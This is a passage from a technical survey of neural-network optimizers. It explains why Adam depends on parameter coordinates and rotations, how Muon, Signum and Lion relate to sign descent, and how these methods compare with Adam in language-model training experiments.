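Training of a small image-classifying transformer slowed by 96% when the rotation mixed all the weights. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that SGD trains well, trained at nearly the same speed as before. This is consistent with Adam gaining little from the coordinates of convolutional networks.

The last row of the table uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix G as U S Vᵀ. Here U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and S is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, the singular values. When G is the gradient, multiplying it by Uᵀ on the left and V on the right gives the diagonal matrix S. Maes and colleagues recomputed the decomposition every few hundred steps and ran Adam in the coordinates given by U and V. So Adam does better in the standard coordinates than in random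 ones, but the standard ones are not the best available.

When Maes and colleagues rotated one type of layer at a time, the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token, was the most sensitive. Rotating only within each token's vector did no noticeable harm, so the damage came from mixing different tokens. They suspect this is because some tokens occur far more often than others.

Under a global rotation, Adam's running averages of the squared gradient became more alike across coordinates, so Adam gave all parameters similar effective learning rates, as SGD does. Maes and colleagues kept the same learning rate and other settings for every rotation, so retuning might reduce the slowdowns they measured.

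### Why a theory of Adam has to mention coordinates

Many proofs about optimizers assume only that the loss has some general property, such as a limit on how fast its gradient changes with Euclidean distance. Maes and colleagues argue that such assumptions can't fully explain Adam's advantage. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. SGD has the same loss at every step on a problem and on any rotated copy of it.
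2. An assumption that doesn't mention coordinates holds for a problem exactly when it holds for every rotated copy, with the same constants.
3. A proof of Adam's advantage that rests only on such assumptions therefore guarantees the same advantage on every rotated copy.
4. In practice, Adam trains transformers more slowly on randomly rotated copies, while SGD trains just as fast.
5. Such a proof can therefore account only for the part of Adam's advantage that survives rotation. The rest depends on how the loss is oriented relative to the coordinates.

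The fourth premise is the empirical one, and the reservation about retuning applies to it. The argument also doesn't show that coordinates explain the whole gap between SGD and Adam. The 16% slowdown on GPT-2 is small beside the differences in final loss between the two on language models, although speed and final loss are different measures. A good part of Adam's advantage on these models probably remains after rotation, and a theory that ignores coordinates could still explain that part.

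Of the 14 common assumptions that Maes and colleagues list, ten make no reference to coordinates, including convexity and the usual smoothness bound. They tested three that do, and none matched Adam's behaviour under all the rotations:

- A limit on the largest entry of the gradient: the measured limit fell from 0.883 to 0.015 under a global rotation, which predicts better training, but Adam trained worse.
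- A Hessian whose important entries lie in blocks, one per neuron: entries within a neuron were much larger than the others. The small entries outside the layer were so numerous, however, that they accounted for most of the change in the gradient along Adam's update.
- A small sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries: this sum rose under global rotations and fell under the rotations aligned with the gradient, as it should. It also rose under output-wise rotations, where Adam trained slightly better.

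The third idea comes closest. It is a stand-in for smoothness measured by the largest coordinate change.

Rotating the coordinates can also change which solution Adam finds. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied a two-dimensional classification task on which gradient descent learns a straight boundary and Adam learns a curved one closer to the ideal. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. They proved this effect for sign descent and observed it in experiments with Adam. Choosing new coordinates based on correlations between the gradient's components restored the curved boundary.

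### Low-rank solutions

Many problems have more parameters than data, so infinitely many solutions fit perfectly and the optimizer determines which one training finds. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies this for models that write a matrix W as a product UVᵀ. Multiplying U and V by the same rotation leaves W unchanged, much as doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged.

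The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and gradient descent tends to find solutions of low rank when U and V start near zero. When gradient descent fits a product of two numbers, uv, to a target s, starting from equal and tiny u and v, u at first grows at a rate of about s times its current size. In the time u grows a thousandfold for a target of 10, it only doubles for a target of 1. Likewise, with matrices, the large singular values fill in first and the small ones stay near zero. Adam moves every u by roughly η per step, so u initially grows as fast for small targets as for large ones.

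Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from about 460 linear measurements, far fewer than its 1,600 entries. All nine fitted the measurements almost exactly. The error below is the distance from the true matrix relative to that matrix's size, averaged over three seeds. The effective rank measures how widely the singular values are spread.

| Method | Recovery error | Effective rank |
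|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| Adam with a denominator shared along each row | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| Adam with one denominator for all coordinates | 0.201 | 5.4 |

All four rotation-equivariant methods (gradient descent, the one-denominator version of Adam, Muon and a related matrix method called Shampoo) had lower errors than all five coordinate-wise methods (Adam, RMSProp, Signum, Lion and Adafactor). Sharing the denominator along rows makes Adam equivariant to the rotation but still gives different rows different step sizes. This change closed about 30% of the error gap between Adam and the one-denominator version, so most of the gap came from unequal step sizes rather than the lack of equivariance.

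Rotation-equivariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for good recovery. One equivariant method that Singh built had an error of 0.61, higher than Adam's. Signum, which is not equivariant, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

The same effect appears in attention. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition, with the two models in each pair identical except that one had its query and key matrices rotated together. Under SGD, the two models differed only by rounding error. Under Adam, their outputs differed from the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. The changes Adam made to those products also had a higher effective rank than SGD's (17.1 vs. 12.3).

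These results concern which solution an optimizer reaches, and a low-rank solution helps only if the true solution is close to low rank. They provide little direct evidence about the Adam-SGD gap, but their mechanism is relevant. The one-denominator version of Adam needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the measurements, because it did not speed up the weak coordinates. Gradient descent's lag protects it from fitting spurious detail, but may be a disadvantage when the detail is worth learning.

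### Muon: a sign for matrices

Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced for the hidden layers of neural networks, keeps the sign method's equal steps but drops its dependence on coordinates. It computes a running average M of a weight matrix's gradients, writes it as U S Vᵀ, and updates the weights in the direction

U Vᵀ

This sets every nonzero singular value of M to 1, just as the ordinary sign function sets every nonzero number to +1 or −1. Rotating the rows or columns of M rotates U or V but doesn't change the singular values, so the update rotates in the same way.

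For example, suppose M is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01. The entrywise sign and Muon both give the identity matrix. Now rotate the rows by 30 degrees, compute the update, and rotate it back. Muon gives the identity again. The entrywise sign gives

[1.37, −0.37; 0.37, 1.37]

where the semicolon separates the rows, so its update depends on the coordinates.

Computing a full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon repeats a short calculation made of matrix products:

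M ← 1.5 M − 0.5 M Mᵀ M

After an initial scaling makes all the singular values small enough, each round changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Sign descent takes the steepest step for a given largest coordinate change, while Muon takes the steepest step for a given spectral norm, the most that the update matrix can stretch any vector.

Lau and Su (*Symmetry-Compatible Matrix-Gradient Methods*, 2026) proved that an update rule commutes with all rotations of rows and columns if and only if it keeps the gradient's singular vectors, U and V, and changes at most its singular values. The key step is to flip the signs of one row and the matching column of a diagonal matrix. The matrix stays the same, so the update must too, which forces the update's off-diagonal entries to be zero. Gradient descent, which leaves the singular values unchanged,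 and Muon, which sets them to 1, both belong to this family, while entrywise rules such as Adam's generally fall outside it. Muon still doesn't solve Kim's problem, because its update ignores the size of the gradient and the query-key twins drift apart as they do under Adam.

Muon has spread quickly. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with it, and PyTorch reports that Zhipu AI also used it for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

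Muon is rarely used alone. According to PyTorch's documentation, biases and embeddings should be trained with a standard method such as AdamW. *MuonIO* (2026) recounts that Jordan and colleagues acknowledged that the exception for the output layer did not follow from theory and was "driven by empirics". Biases and normalization weights are vectors. A vector's only singular value is its length, so Muon's rule would reduce to dividing the update by its length, as normalized SGD does.

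Each row of an embedding matrix belongs to one token, so reordering the rows is harmless, but rotating them would blend unrelated tokens. This agrees with the rotation experiments, in which Adam performed worse when a rotation mixed tokens but not when it stayed within one token's vector. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, turn this observation into the design rule that each layer's update should commute with exactly the transformations that make sense for that layer. For embeddings, one such update rescales each token's row according to its length. In their pre-training runs, replacing AdamW with updates of this kind on the embedding and output matrices consistently lowered the final validation loss, modestly on the smallest model and more on a larger one.

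To save memory, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaces AdamW for the embeddings and output layer with momentum followed by Sinkhorn balancing, which alternately rescales rows and columns to even out their sizes. It keeps AdamW for normalization weights, biases and scaling factors.

Symmetry is unlikely to be the whole reason that Muon works. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* (Frans, 2025) compared Muon with SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates derived from the correlations between the gradient's rows and between its columns. The singular values of Muon's updates were almost exactly equal to 1, while SOAP's were spread by a factor of 2 to 3 and Adam's by about 12. SOAP still made more progress per step than Muon, so equal singular values are not all that matters. Frans traced SOAP's advantage to its division by a running average of squares, which Adam also uses and Muon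 lacks. Adding that division to Muon improved it by almost as much as Muon had improved on Adam.

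## Adam as sign descent with steps shortened by noise

Neither Adam's update nor sign descent's changes when a coordinate of the gradient is multiplied by a positive constant. In each coordinate, Adam's update is a sign times a number that shrinks as the gradient gets noisier. Without noise, that number is 1 and Adam's update is the same as sign descent's.

### Setting Adam's constants to zero

Set β1 = β2 = ε = 0. Each running average then keeps nothing from the past, so m = g and v = g², and the bias corrections divide by 1. The update becomes

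w ← w − η g / √(g²) = w − η g / |g| = w − η sign(g)

which is exactly sign descent without momentum. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, pointed out this reduction in the paper that established the modern method. They wanted to cut network traffic between machines that train one model together. A machine that sends only signs transmits one bit per parameter instead of 32, and a server can combine the signs by majority vote. The idea has a forerunner in Rprop, a method from the early 1990s that uses only the gradient's sign and lengthens or shortens each weight's step depending on whether that sign persists or flips.

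Nobody trains language models with both betas at zero. For ordinary betas, the relevant comparison is with Signum, which Bernstein and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

w ← w − η sign(m)

Given the same gradients and β = β1, Adam and Signum move every parameter in the same direction and differ only in step length. When the gradient is steady, the step lengths also agree. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows, in a continuous-time analysis of a certain class of networks, that m̂/√v̂ tends to the sign of the gradient late in training. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) calls Adam's behaviour identical to Signum's, but that claim is too strong when gradients are noisy.

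### How noise shortens the step

Let β1 and β2 share a nonzero value β, and keep ε = 0. Both averages then give each past gradient the same weight, so v − m² is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is a variance. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, work out how it changes when a new gradient g arrives. Write m′ and v′ for the updated averages. Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

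v′ − m′² = βv + (1 − β)g² − (βm + (1 − β)g)²

= β(v − m²) + β(1 − β)(g − m)²

So the variance estimate σ² = v − m² keeps a fraction β of its old value and grows with the squared gap between the new gradient and the momentum. Neither term can be negative. Substituting v = m² + σ² into Adam's quotient gives

m / √v = m / √(m² + σ²) = sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²)

If the gradient never varies, σ² is zero and the step is the full η. If the noise σ is three times the signal |m|, the step is η/√10, or about 0.32η. For example, a gradient that is 4 or −2 with equal probability has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so Adam with a long average moves that parameter by about 0.32η per step, while Signum moves it by η.

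The "noise" in this formula includes every fluctuation of the gradient, not only those from minibatch sampling. Suppose a parameter jumps over its minimum at every step, so its gradient alternates between +a and −a. With β = 0.9, the magnitude of m shrinks to about 0.05a while √v stays at a, so Adam's step shrinks to about 0.05η. Signum keeps taking steps of size η until the learning rate falls.

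### The split into sign and variance

Balles and Hennig (2017) introduced the split of Adam's update into a sign and a variance factor in *Dissecting Adam*. They wrote the same expression for any pair of betas and treated v − m² as an estimate of the gradient's variance, assuming that the gradient distribution stays roughly constant over the memory of both averages.

The assumption can fail badly when m and v average over different time spans. In the earlier example of a gradient that grows by 1% per step, with β = (0.9, 0.999), m settles at 0.918g and √v at 0.220g. The variance estimate v − m² is then about −0.79g², which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. Balles and Hennig used equal betas when they estimated variances for a new optimizer, because they reasoned that both averages should describe the same stretch of gradients.

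Orvieto and Gower prove that v − m² is a running average of squared deviations between momentum and gradient if and only if β1 = β2. They also show that the two averages solve an estimation problem. They model each gradient as a draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance drift slowly. After each new gradient, they choose the mean and variance that make that gradient likely, with a penalty for moving far from the previous estimates. The solution is exactly m′ and v′ − m′² from the derivation above, and a heavier penalty corresponds to a larger β. In their experiments at three batch sizes, setting β2 equal to β1 never raised perplexity by more than 0.3 points over the best β2 they tried.

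This accounts for the averages but not for the quotient, as Orvieto and Gower acknowledge. Balles and Hennig offer a partial reason for it. Suppose we want to move along the sign of the true gradient but can observe only the sign of a noisy one. Multiplying the noisy sign by a factor γ brings it closest to the true sign, in average squared distance, when

γ = 2ρ − 1

where ρ is the probability that the noisy sign is right. At ρ = 0.5 the sign carries no information and γ is zero. For normally distributed noise, the numbers are:

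| Noise relative to signal | Chance that the sign is right | Best factor | Adam's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The match is close, but it holds for the sign of a single gradient, while Adam applies its factor to the sign of the momentum, where averaging has already removed much of the noise. With β = 0.9, the noise in the momentum m is only 0.23 times the noise in the gradient g. If the gradient's noise is three times its signal, the sign of m is right about 93% of the time and the best factor is 0.85. Adam therefore shortens the step far more than this criterion justifies.

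Averaging also leaves some noise in m, which limits how short Adam's steps get. For a parameter whose gradient is pure noise, Adam's typical step is about 0.23η with both betas at 0.9 and 0.16η with both at 0.95. Signum takes a full step of η in a random direction, which probably helps explain why it needs a lower learning rate than Adam. In one chart, Orvieto and Gower rescaled Signum's learning rates about tenfold to show them next to Adam's.

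### Does the shortening matter?

Tuning the learning rate compensates for any constant factor shared by all parameters, so Adam can improve on Signum only if the factor differs between parameters or changes over time.

Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, tested how much it matters that the noise factors differ between parameters. They trained small convolutional networks on two image datasets with ordinary Adam, with the noise factors randomly shuffled among the parameters of each weight matrix, and with every factor replaced by its matrix's average. All three versions performed very similarly. The shuffling left differences between matrices intact, so the test doesn't show whether those differences matter.

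Earlier, Balles and Hennig had compared all four combinations of taking the sign and shortening steps by noise: SGD, Signum, Adam, and SGD with noise-shortened steps. On three image tasks, the results depended mainly on whether the method used the sign. The noise factor helped in some cases and never hurt. On the fourth task, predicting the next character of *War and Peace* with a small recurrent network, the two methods without the sign did better. That network had a vocabulary of only 83 characters and was not a transformer, so the result is weak evidence about today's language models.

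The noise factor does seem to matter for transformers. Orvieto and Gower found that Signum closes most of the gap between SGD and Adam but remains measurably worse than Adam. Adding a fixed constant to Signum's denominator in place of σ² brought little or no improvement, so the benefit of the variance term apparently depends on its varying.

### The steepest step inside a box

Sign descent takes the steepest step for a given largest coordinate change, and a short calculation shows why. For a small step d, the loss changes by approximately

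g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

Suppose that no coordinate may change by more than η. Each term gᵢdᵢ depends only on its own coordinate, so we can minimize the terms separately. The minimum of gᵢdᵢ is −η|gᵢ|, at dᵢ = −η sign(gᵢ), which is the sign descent step.

Other bounds give other optimizers. Take a gradient of (3, 4) and a bound of 0.1:

| What the bound limits | Steepest step | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
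| Largest coordinate change | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| Euclidean length | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

These are sign descent, normalized SGD, and coordinate descent, which moves only the parameter with the largest gradient. Sign descent's larger predicted fall in the loss doesn't make it better, because its bound allows a longer step. The curvature of the loss determines which bound suits it.

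Adam can be viewed the same way, with a separate limit for each parameter. Orvieto and Gower describe its step as the steepest one when parameter i may move by at most η/√(1 + σᵢ²/mᵢ²). This limit is smaller for parameters with noisier gradients.

Bernstein and colleagues show that equal steps can help, using a quadratic loss over 100 parameters with noise of standard deviation 100 added to the gradient of just one of them. SGD's steps then consist mostly of noise in that coordinate, unless the learning rate is very low. Sign descent moves the noisy parameter no further than the other 99, and it converges faster. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that the size of each layer's update in sign descent doesn't depend on the layer's gradient, and suggests this may explain its advantage on language models, whose gradient norms vary widely between layers.

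### Why Adam is not an approximate Newton's method

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature. On the parabola ½h(w − w*)², the gradient is h(w − w*), so dividing by the curvature h gives the exact distance to the minimum. Suppose one parameter has a curvature of 100 and is 0.02 from its minimum, and another has a curvature of 1 and is 2 from its minimum. Both gradients are 2. Newton's method moves the parameters by 0.02 and 2, so both reach their minima, while sign descent moves both by η. The gradient and its square are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the right step size.

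The idea that Adam approximates a second-order method comes from its denominator. Kingma and Ba related v̂ to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are averages of squared gradients. Natural gradient descent, a relative of Newton's method, uses this matrix as its curvature matrix. Balles and Hennig object that Adam divides by √v̂ rather than v̂. Even dividing by v̂ would not approximate a second-order step when gradients are steady, because v̂ is then g² and the step would be 1/g, which shrinks as the parameter gets further from its minimum. Adam's v̂ also differs from the Fisher diagonal because Adam squares gradients computed from the actual data, while the Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's predictions.

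*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (Paka-Hegde, 2026) compared the two methods on four toy problems, the largest with 692 parameters. On a linear regression, where natural gradient descent coincides with Newton's method, natural gradient descent converged in 18 steps and Adam in about 600. When the variances of the input features differed by a factor of 10,000, natural gradient descent took 44 steps and Adam about 1,000. The learning rates were chosen for stability rather than speed, so the ratios are rough. The experiments also measured how far Adam's direction was from the natural gradient, but this measure grows for every optimizer as the gradient vanishes, even for natural gradient descent, so its high values for Adam mean little.

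### When the sign points the wrong way

Suppose one parameter's gradient is +1 with probability 0.9 and −19 with probability 0.1. Its mean is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1

so the parameter should increase. But the average sign is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8

and sign descent decreases the parameter by 0.8η per step on average. SGD without momentum increases it by η on average, as it should.

Language models produce gradients like this. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 if that token comes next and p otherwise, where p is the probability that the model gave it. If a token makes up 10% of the text but the model always gives it a probability of 5%, the gradient is −0.95 a tenth of the time and +0.05 otherwise, which is the example above divided by 20. If each step used only one position,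 sign descent would lower the score of this token, even though its probability is already too low.

Averaging before taking the sign fixes this. The table gives the probability that the average of n independent gradients has the wrong sign:

| Gradients averaged | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 2% |

Momentum has the same effect by averaging gradients across steps. With β = 0.9, it reduces the variance as much as a batch 19 times larger would. If Signum's momentum is +1 after a long run of +1 gradients, a single gradient of −19 takes it to −1, and it stays negative for seven steps even if every later gradient is +1. Since a gradient of −19 arrives every ten steps on average, the parameter moves in the right direction more than half the time.

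Averaging must come before taking the sign. Averaging the signs instead of the gradients gives +0.8 however long the average runs, so the parameter still moves the wrong way. Orvieto and Gower trained language models with both orders, and taking the sign last worked better.

A long average in Adam's denominator also protects against the problem, even without momentum. In the example, v settles near 37, so Adam divides every gradient by about √37 ≈ 6.1. The −19 stays nineteen times as large as the +1, and the average update has the right direction. Sign descent divides each gradient by its own size, which erases that difference. With long averages in both the numerator and the denominator, Adam moves the parameter the right way by about 0.16η per step.

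In Bernstein and colleagues' convergence bound for Signum, raising the momentum β from 0.9 to 0.99 divides the noise term by about 3.2 but multiplies the curvature term by 10, because the average then gives more weight to gradients computed at old weights. Their theorem for sign descent without momentum instead requires a batch as large as the number of steps. Its proof uses an upper bound of σ/|g| on the chance of a wrong sign, where σ is the noise in the minibatch gradient. This upper bound is loose. For 100 averaged gradients in the example, it gives 60%, while the true chance is 2%.

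Karimireddy and colleagues proved that sign descent can fail to converge on similar examples. Their remedy, error feedback, stores the difference between the intended step and the one taken, then adds it to the next step. Sign descent with error feedback and steps scaled by the gradient's average size converges at the same rate as SGD.

Such skewed gradients are more common with some kinds of data than others. Bernstein and colleagues plotted the noise for randomly chosen parameters of two image networks and found that it was roughly symmetric with a single peak. With noise like that, the sign of the gradient is right more than half the time, however large the noise. Text is less favourable because rare tokens are missing from most batches. A batch of 100,000 tokens gives a reliable average for a token that makes up 10% of the text, but most such batches don't contain a token that occurs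 once in a million positions, and in those batches the gradient only pushes that token's score down.

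## How close Signum and Lion come to Adam

Signum lacks the noise factor that shortens Adam's steps. If that factor matters little, Signum should train language models about as well as Adam while storing half as much optimizer state. Lion is the best-known variant of Signum. Researchers have compared both methods with Adam on models of 110 million to 8 billion parameters, and their results conflict.

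### Lion's rule

Write m for the running average stored after the previous step and g for the new gradient. One step of Lion has three lines:

u = sign(β1 m + (1 − β1) g)

w ← w − η (u + λw)

m ← β2 m + (1 − β2) g

The defaults are β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. The first line mixes the stored average with the new gradient and keeps only the sign. The second moves every parameter by η against that sign and applies weight decay as AdamW does. The third updates the stored average. If β1 = β2, the mix in the first line equals the updated average, so Lion is the same as Signum.

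Lion's two constants let it average over a long history and still respond quickly to a new gradient. The newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, as in Signum with β = 0.9, but the remaining 0.9 is spread over roughly the last 100 steps instead of the last 10. The ten latest gradients carry 18% of the weight in Lion and 65% in Signum. Suppose the momentum m is −1 and a gradient of 5 arrives. Both methods compute −0.4 and move the parameter in the same direction. Signum then stores −0.4, while Lion stores −0.94, so the outlier affects Lion's later steps much less.

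Lion stores one number per parameter, while Adam stores two. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Lion, reports that an image-classifying transformer with 87 million parameters needed at least 16 of Google's TPU v4 chips with AdamW at a batch size of 4,096, but only 8 with Lion. Lion's steps were also 2–15% faster.

### How a program search found it

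Chen and colleagues treated an optimizer as a short program that receives the weights, the gradient and two stored arrays and returns an update. The programs could use 45 mathematical functions. An evolutionary search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, added, deleted or altered one statement in the copy, and dropped the oldest program. To score a program, the search trained a small model with it, which took less than 20 minutes on one chip. The whole search used about 3,000 chip-days. The best of two million programs found by random search was still far behind AdamW.

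Many programs that did well on the small tasks did worse on bigger ones, so candidates then had to beat the baseline on tasks 10 and 100 times larger. The winning program contained no sign function. It squared the momentum, took the square root, and divided the momentum by the result:

m / √(m²) = sign(m)

The same algebra reduces Adam to sign descent. The program also had an arcsine and a clipping step, which Chen and colleagues removed by hand without losing quality. They merged the two averages that updated its memory, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, into one with a constant of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

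### Lion's results in 2023

The baseline in the table is AdamW, or Adafactor for the largest models. Adafactor is a version of Adam that saves memory by storing only row and column averages of the squared gradients.

| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Image transformer (87M) on ImageNet, accuracy | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| Same model with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy | 76.34% | 76.45% |
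| Image-text model, ImageNet accuracy without training on its labels | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuned 11B language model, average on language-understanding tests | 91.08 | 91.60 |
| 7.5B language model, average on text-generation tasks with one example given | 24.1 | 24.7 |

In language modelling, Lion's advantage shrank as the data grew. On Wikipedia text and books, models of 110 to 731 million parameters reached lower perplexity with Lion than with AdamW, and the larger ones trained 1.5 to 2 times faster. Chen and colleagues then trained models of 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, with 3 million tokens per batch, and saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor. The models trained with Lion still scored slightly higher on downstream tasks, but Chen and colleagues considered perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

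The vision results are weaker evidence about optimization than the accuracies suggest. The 87-million-parameter image transformer reached about 2 points higher validation accuracy under Lion than under AdamW, but its final training error was also higher. Lion therefore helped that model generalize, perhaps because the sign adds noise to the updates. The gap between Adam and SGD on language models, by contrast, is mostly a difference in how far training lowers the loss.

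Chen and colleagues also tested Signum, which is plain sign-momentum. On the same image transformer with strong augmentation, it reached 79.54% accuracy with β = 0.9 and 79.90% with β = 0.99, slightly below AdamW's 80.12%. They report a similar ordering on a language-modelling task.

### Signum and Adam with extensive tuning

Orvieto and Gower ran the most thorough comparison of Signum and Adam. They trained transformers with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens of web text, books and code, or 20 tokens per parameter. Each batch held 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 524,000 tokens, so a run lasted only about 6,200 steps. They tried 200 combinations of learning rate, β1 and β2 for Adam, 70 settings for Signum, and more than 130 for the versions of SGD. They then reran each method's best setting with two more seeds. The losses in the table are the logarithms of the perplexities.

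| Method | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 | 3.08 |
| Signum | 23.23 | 3.15 |
| RMSprop (no momentum) | 27.04 | 3.30 |
| SGD with coordinate clipping | 33.40 | 3.51 |
| Sign descent | 36.78 | 3.60 |
| SGD with norm clipping | 37.76 | 3.63 |
| SGD | 53.62 | 3.98 |

Signum closes 96% of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam:

(53.62 − 23.23) / (53.62 − 21.86) = 0.96

Signum closes 93% of the loss gap between plain SGD and Adam. But plain SGD is an unstable baseline, and its perplexity varied by about 5 points either way across seeds, compared with 0.2 for Adam. SGD with norm clipping is a fairer baseline because the Adam runs also used norm clipping. Against that baseline, Signum closes 91% of the perplexity gap and 89% of the loss gap.

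The remaining difference in loss is 0.06. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even this small gap matters: Adam reached Signum's final loss with three quarters of the tokens. Most of the Adam runs in the grid beat the best Signum run, so Adam's advantage doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

The result for coordinate clipping is hard to interpret. As described, the method limits each gradient's norm to 1 and later caps each coordinate of the momentum at 1. An average of gradients whose norms are at most 1 can't have a coordinate above 1, so the cap should have no effect. Yet it lowered perplexity by more than 4 points, so the code presumably scales the momentum differently from the written formula.

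### Equal betas at two model sizes

In the same grid, the best β2 for Adam rose with β1, and setting β2 equal to β1 was close to the best choice throughout. For example, β2 = 0.9875 did badly with β1 = 0.9 but well with β1 = 0.975. The best setting overall was 0.95 for both, with a learning rate of 0.008.

Orvieto and Gower repeated the test on models with about 410 million parameters, using 44 runs of 8.2 billion tokens each. Equal betas were again nearly optimal, and the common setting of (0.9, 0.95) was clearly worse. They trained no Signum models at this size, so the experiment doesn't show whether Signum's deficit grows or shrinks with scale.

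The recommendation may not carry over to much longer runs. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 124 million parameters on up to 16.8 billion tokens, more than 130 tokens per parameter. On the longest runs, AdamW did better with (0.9, 0.999) than with (0.9, 0.95). With β₂ = 0.999, the denominator averages over about 1,000 steps, which is a sixth of a 6,200-step run but less than 1% of a 128,000-step run. This may be why the longer average did no harm in the longest runs.

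### Sign descent resembles Adam only in its algebra

Setting Adam's constants to zero gives sign descent exactly, but at a batch size of half a million tokens, sign descent reached a perplexity of 36.78 and Adam reached 21.86. Sign descent did barely better than norm-clipped SGD with momentum, so taking signs does not by itself produce Adam's results at this batch size.

Averaging over past gradients accounts for the difference. Averaging the gradient before taking the sign, as Signum does, lowers the loss by 0.46. Averaging only the squared gradients in the denominator, as RMSprop does, lowers it by 0.31. Adam does both and lowers it by 0.52, less than the sum, so the benefits partly overlap. This fits the coin-flip arithmetic of skewed gradients, in which either average is enough to stop a parameter from drifting the wrong way. An argument about sign descent without momentum therefore applies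 to Adam only if gradient noise plays little part in the argument.

### Sweeps in which Signum matches Adam

Two large comparisons are more favourable to Signum. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared SGD, Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum on models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Training used about 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, with no weight decay. The researchers found the best learning rate for each optimizer, then varied the other settings one at a time.

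Every method except SGD reached a similar validation loss at every model size, and SGD's loss was higher. The other methods were also about equally tolerant of a badly chosen learning rate, when learning rates were compared relative to each method's best one. The ranking stayed the same when the 150-million-parameter model trained four times longer, and when Zhao and colleagues removed two stabilizing additions from the architecture. SGD was also much more sensitive to its momentum setting.

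Zhao and colleagues also set Adam's β1 and β2 equal, and Adam then behaved very much like Signum as the shared value changed. They suggested that Adam's main benefit over Signum may be that β2 can vary independently of β1. In Orvieto and Gower's results, however, Adam with equal betas beat Signum and gained little from separate ones.

Semenov and colleagues give a more mixed picture. They compared 11 optimizers in about 2,900 training runs, always with sequences of 512 tokens, and found that Signum and Lion depend strongly on batch size. On the 124-million-parameter model:

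- With 16,000 tokens per batch, both did poorly.
- With 131,000, both beat AdamW on runs of 1 and 2 billion tokens but were still clearly behind it at 16.8 billion.
- With 262,000, Signum matched AdamW at 16.8 billion tokens and Lion was slightly ahead.

The improvement did not hold for larger models. On a model with 720 million parameters and batches of 1 million tokens, both sign methods did worse than AdamW. After 44 billion tokens, AdamW also did much better on a 520-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters.

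Some of the settings that helped the sign methods also helped AdamW. With a weight decay of 0.5, Signum and Lion beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 on all but the longest runs. AdamW with 0.5 did too, so part of their advantage came from a weak baseline. The benefit of a longer warmup seems more specific to Lion, which overtook the AdamW baseline when its learning rate rose over the first 6% or 25% of training instead of the first 1.6%. Semenov and colleagues also warn that a popular implementation of Signum stops working when weight decay is on, and they wrote a version with decoupled decay for their tests.

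Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) tested Lion in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, which introduced a version of AdamW with a second, much slower momentum average. Their language model had 110 million parameters and used batches of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 66,000 tokens per batch. They tried seven learning rates and six weight-decay values, along with different momentum and clipping settings. The best Lion run did not beat their tuned AdamW. Semenov and colleagues also found Lion weak at batch sizes in this range.

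### Learning-rate sensitivity

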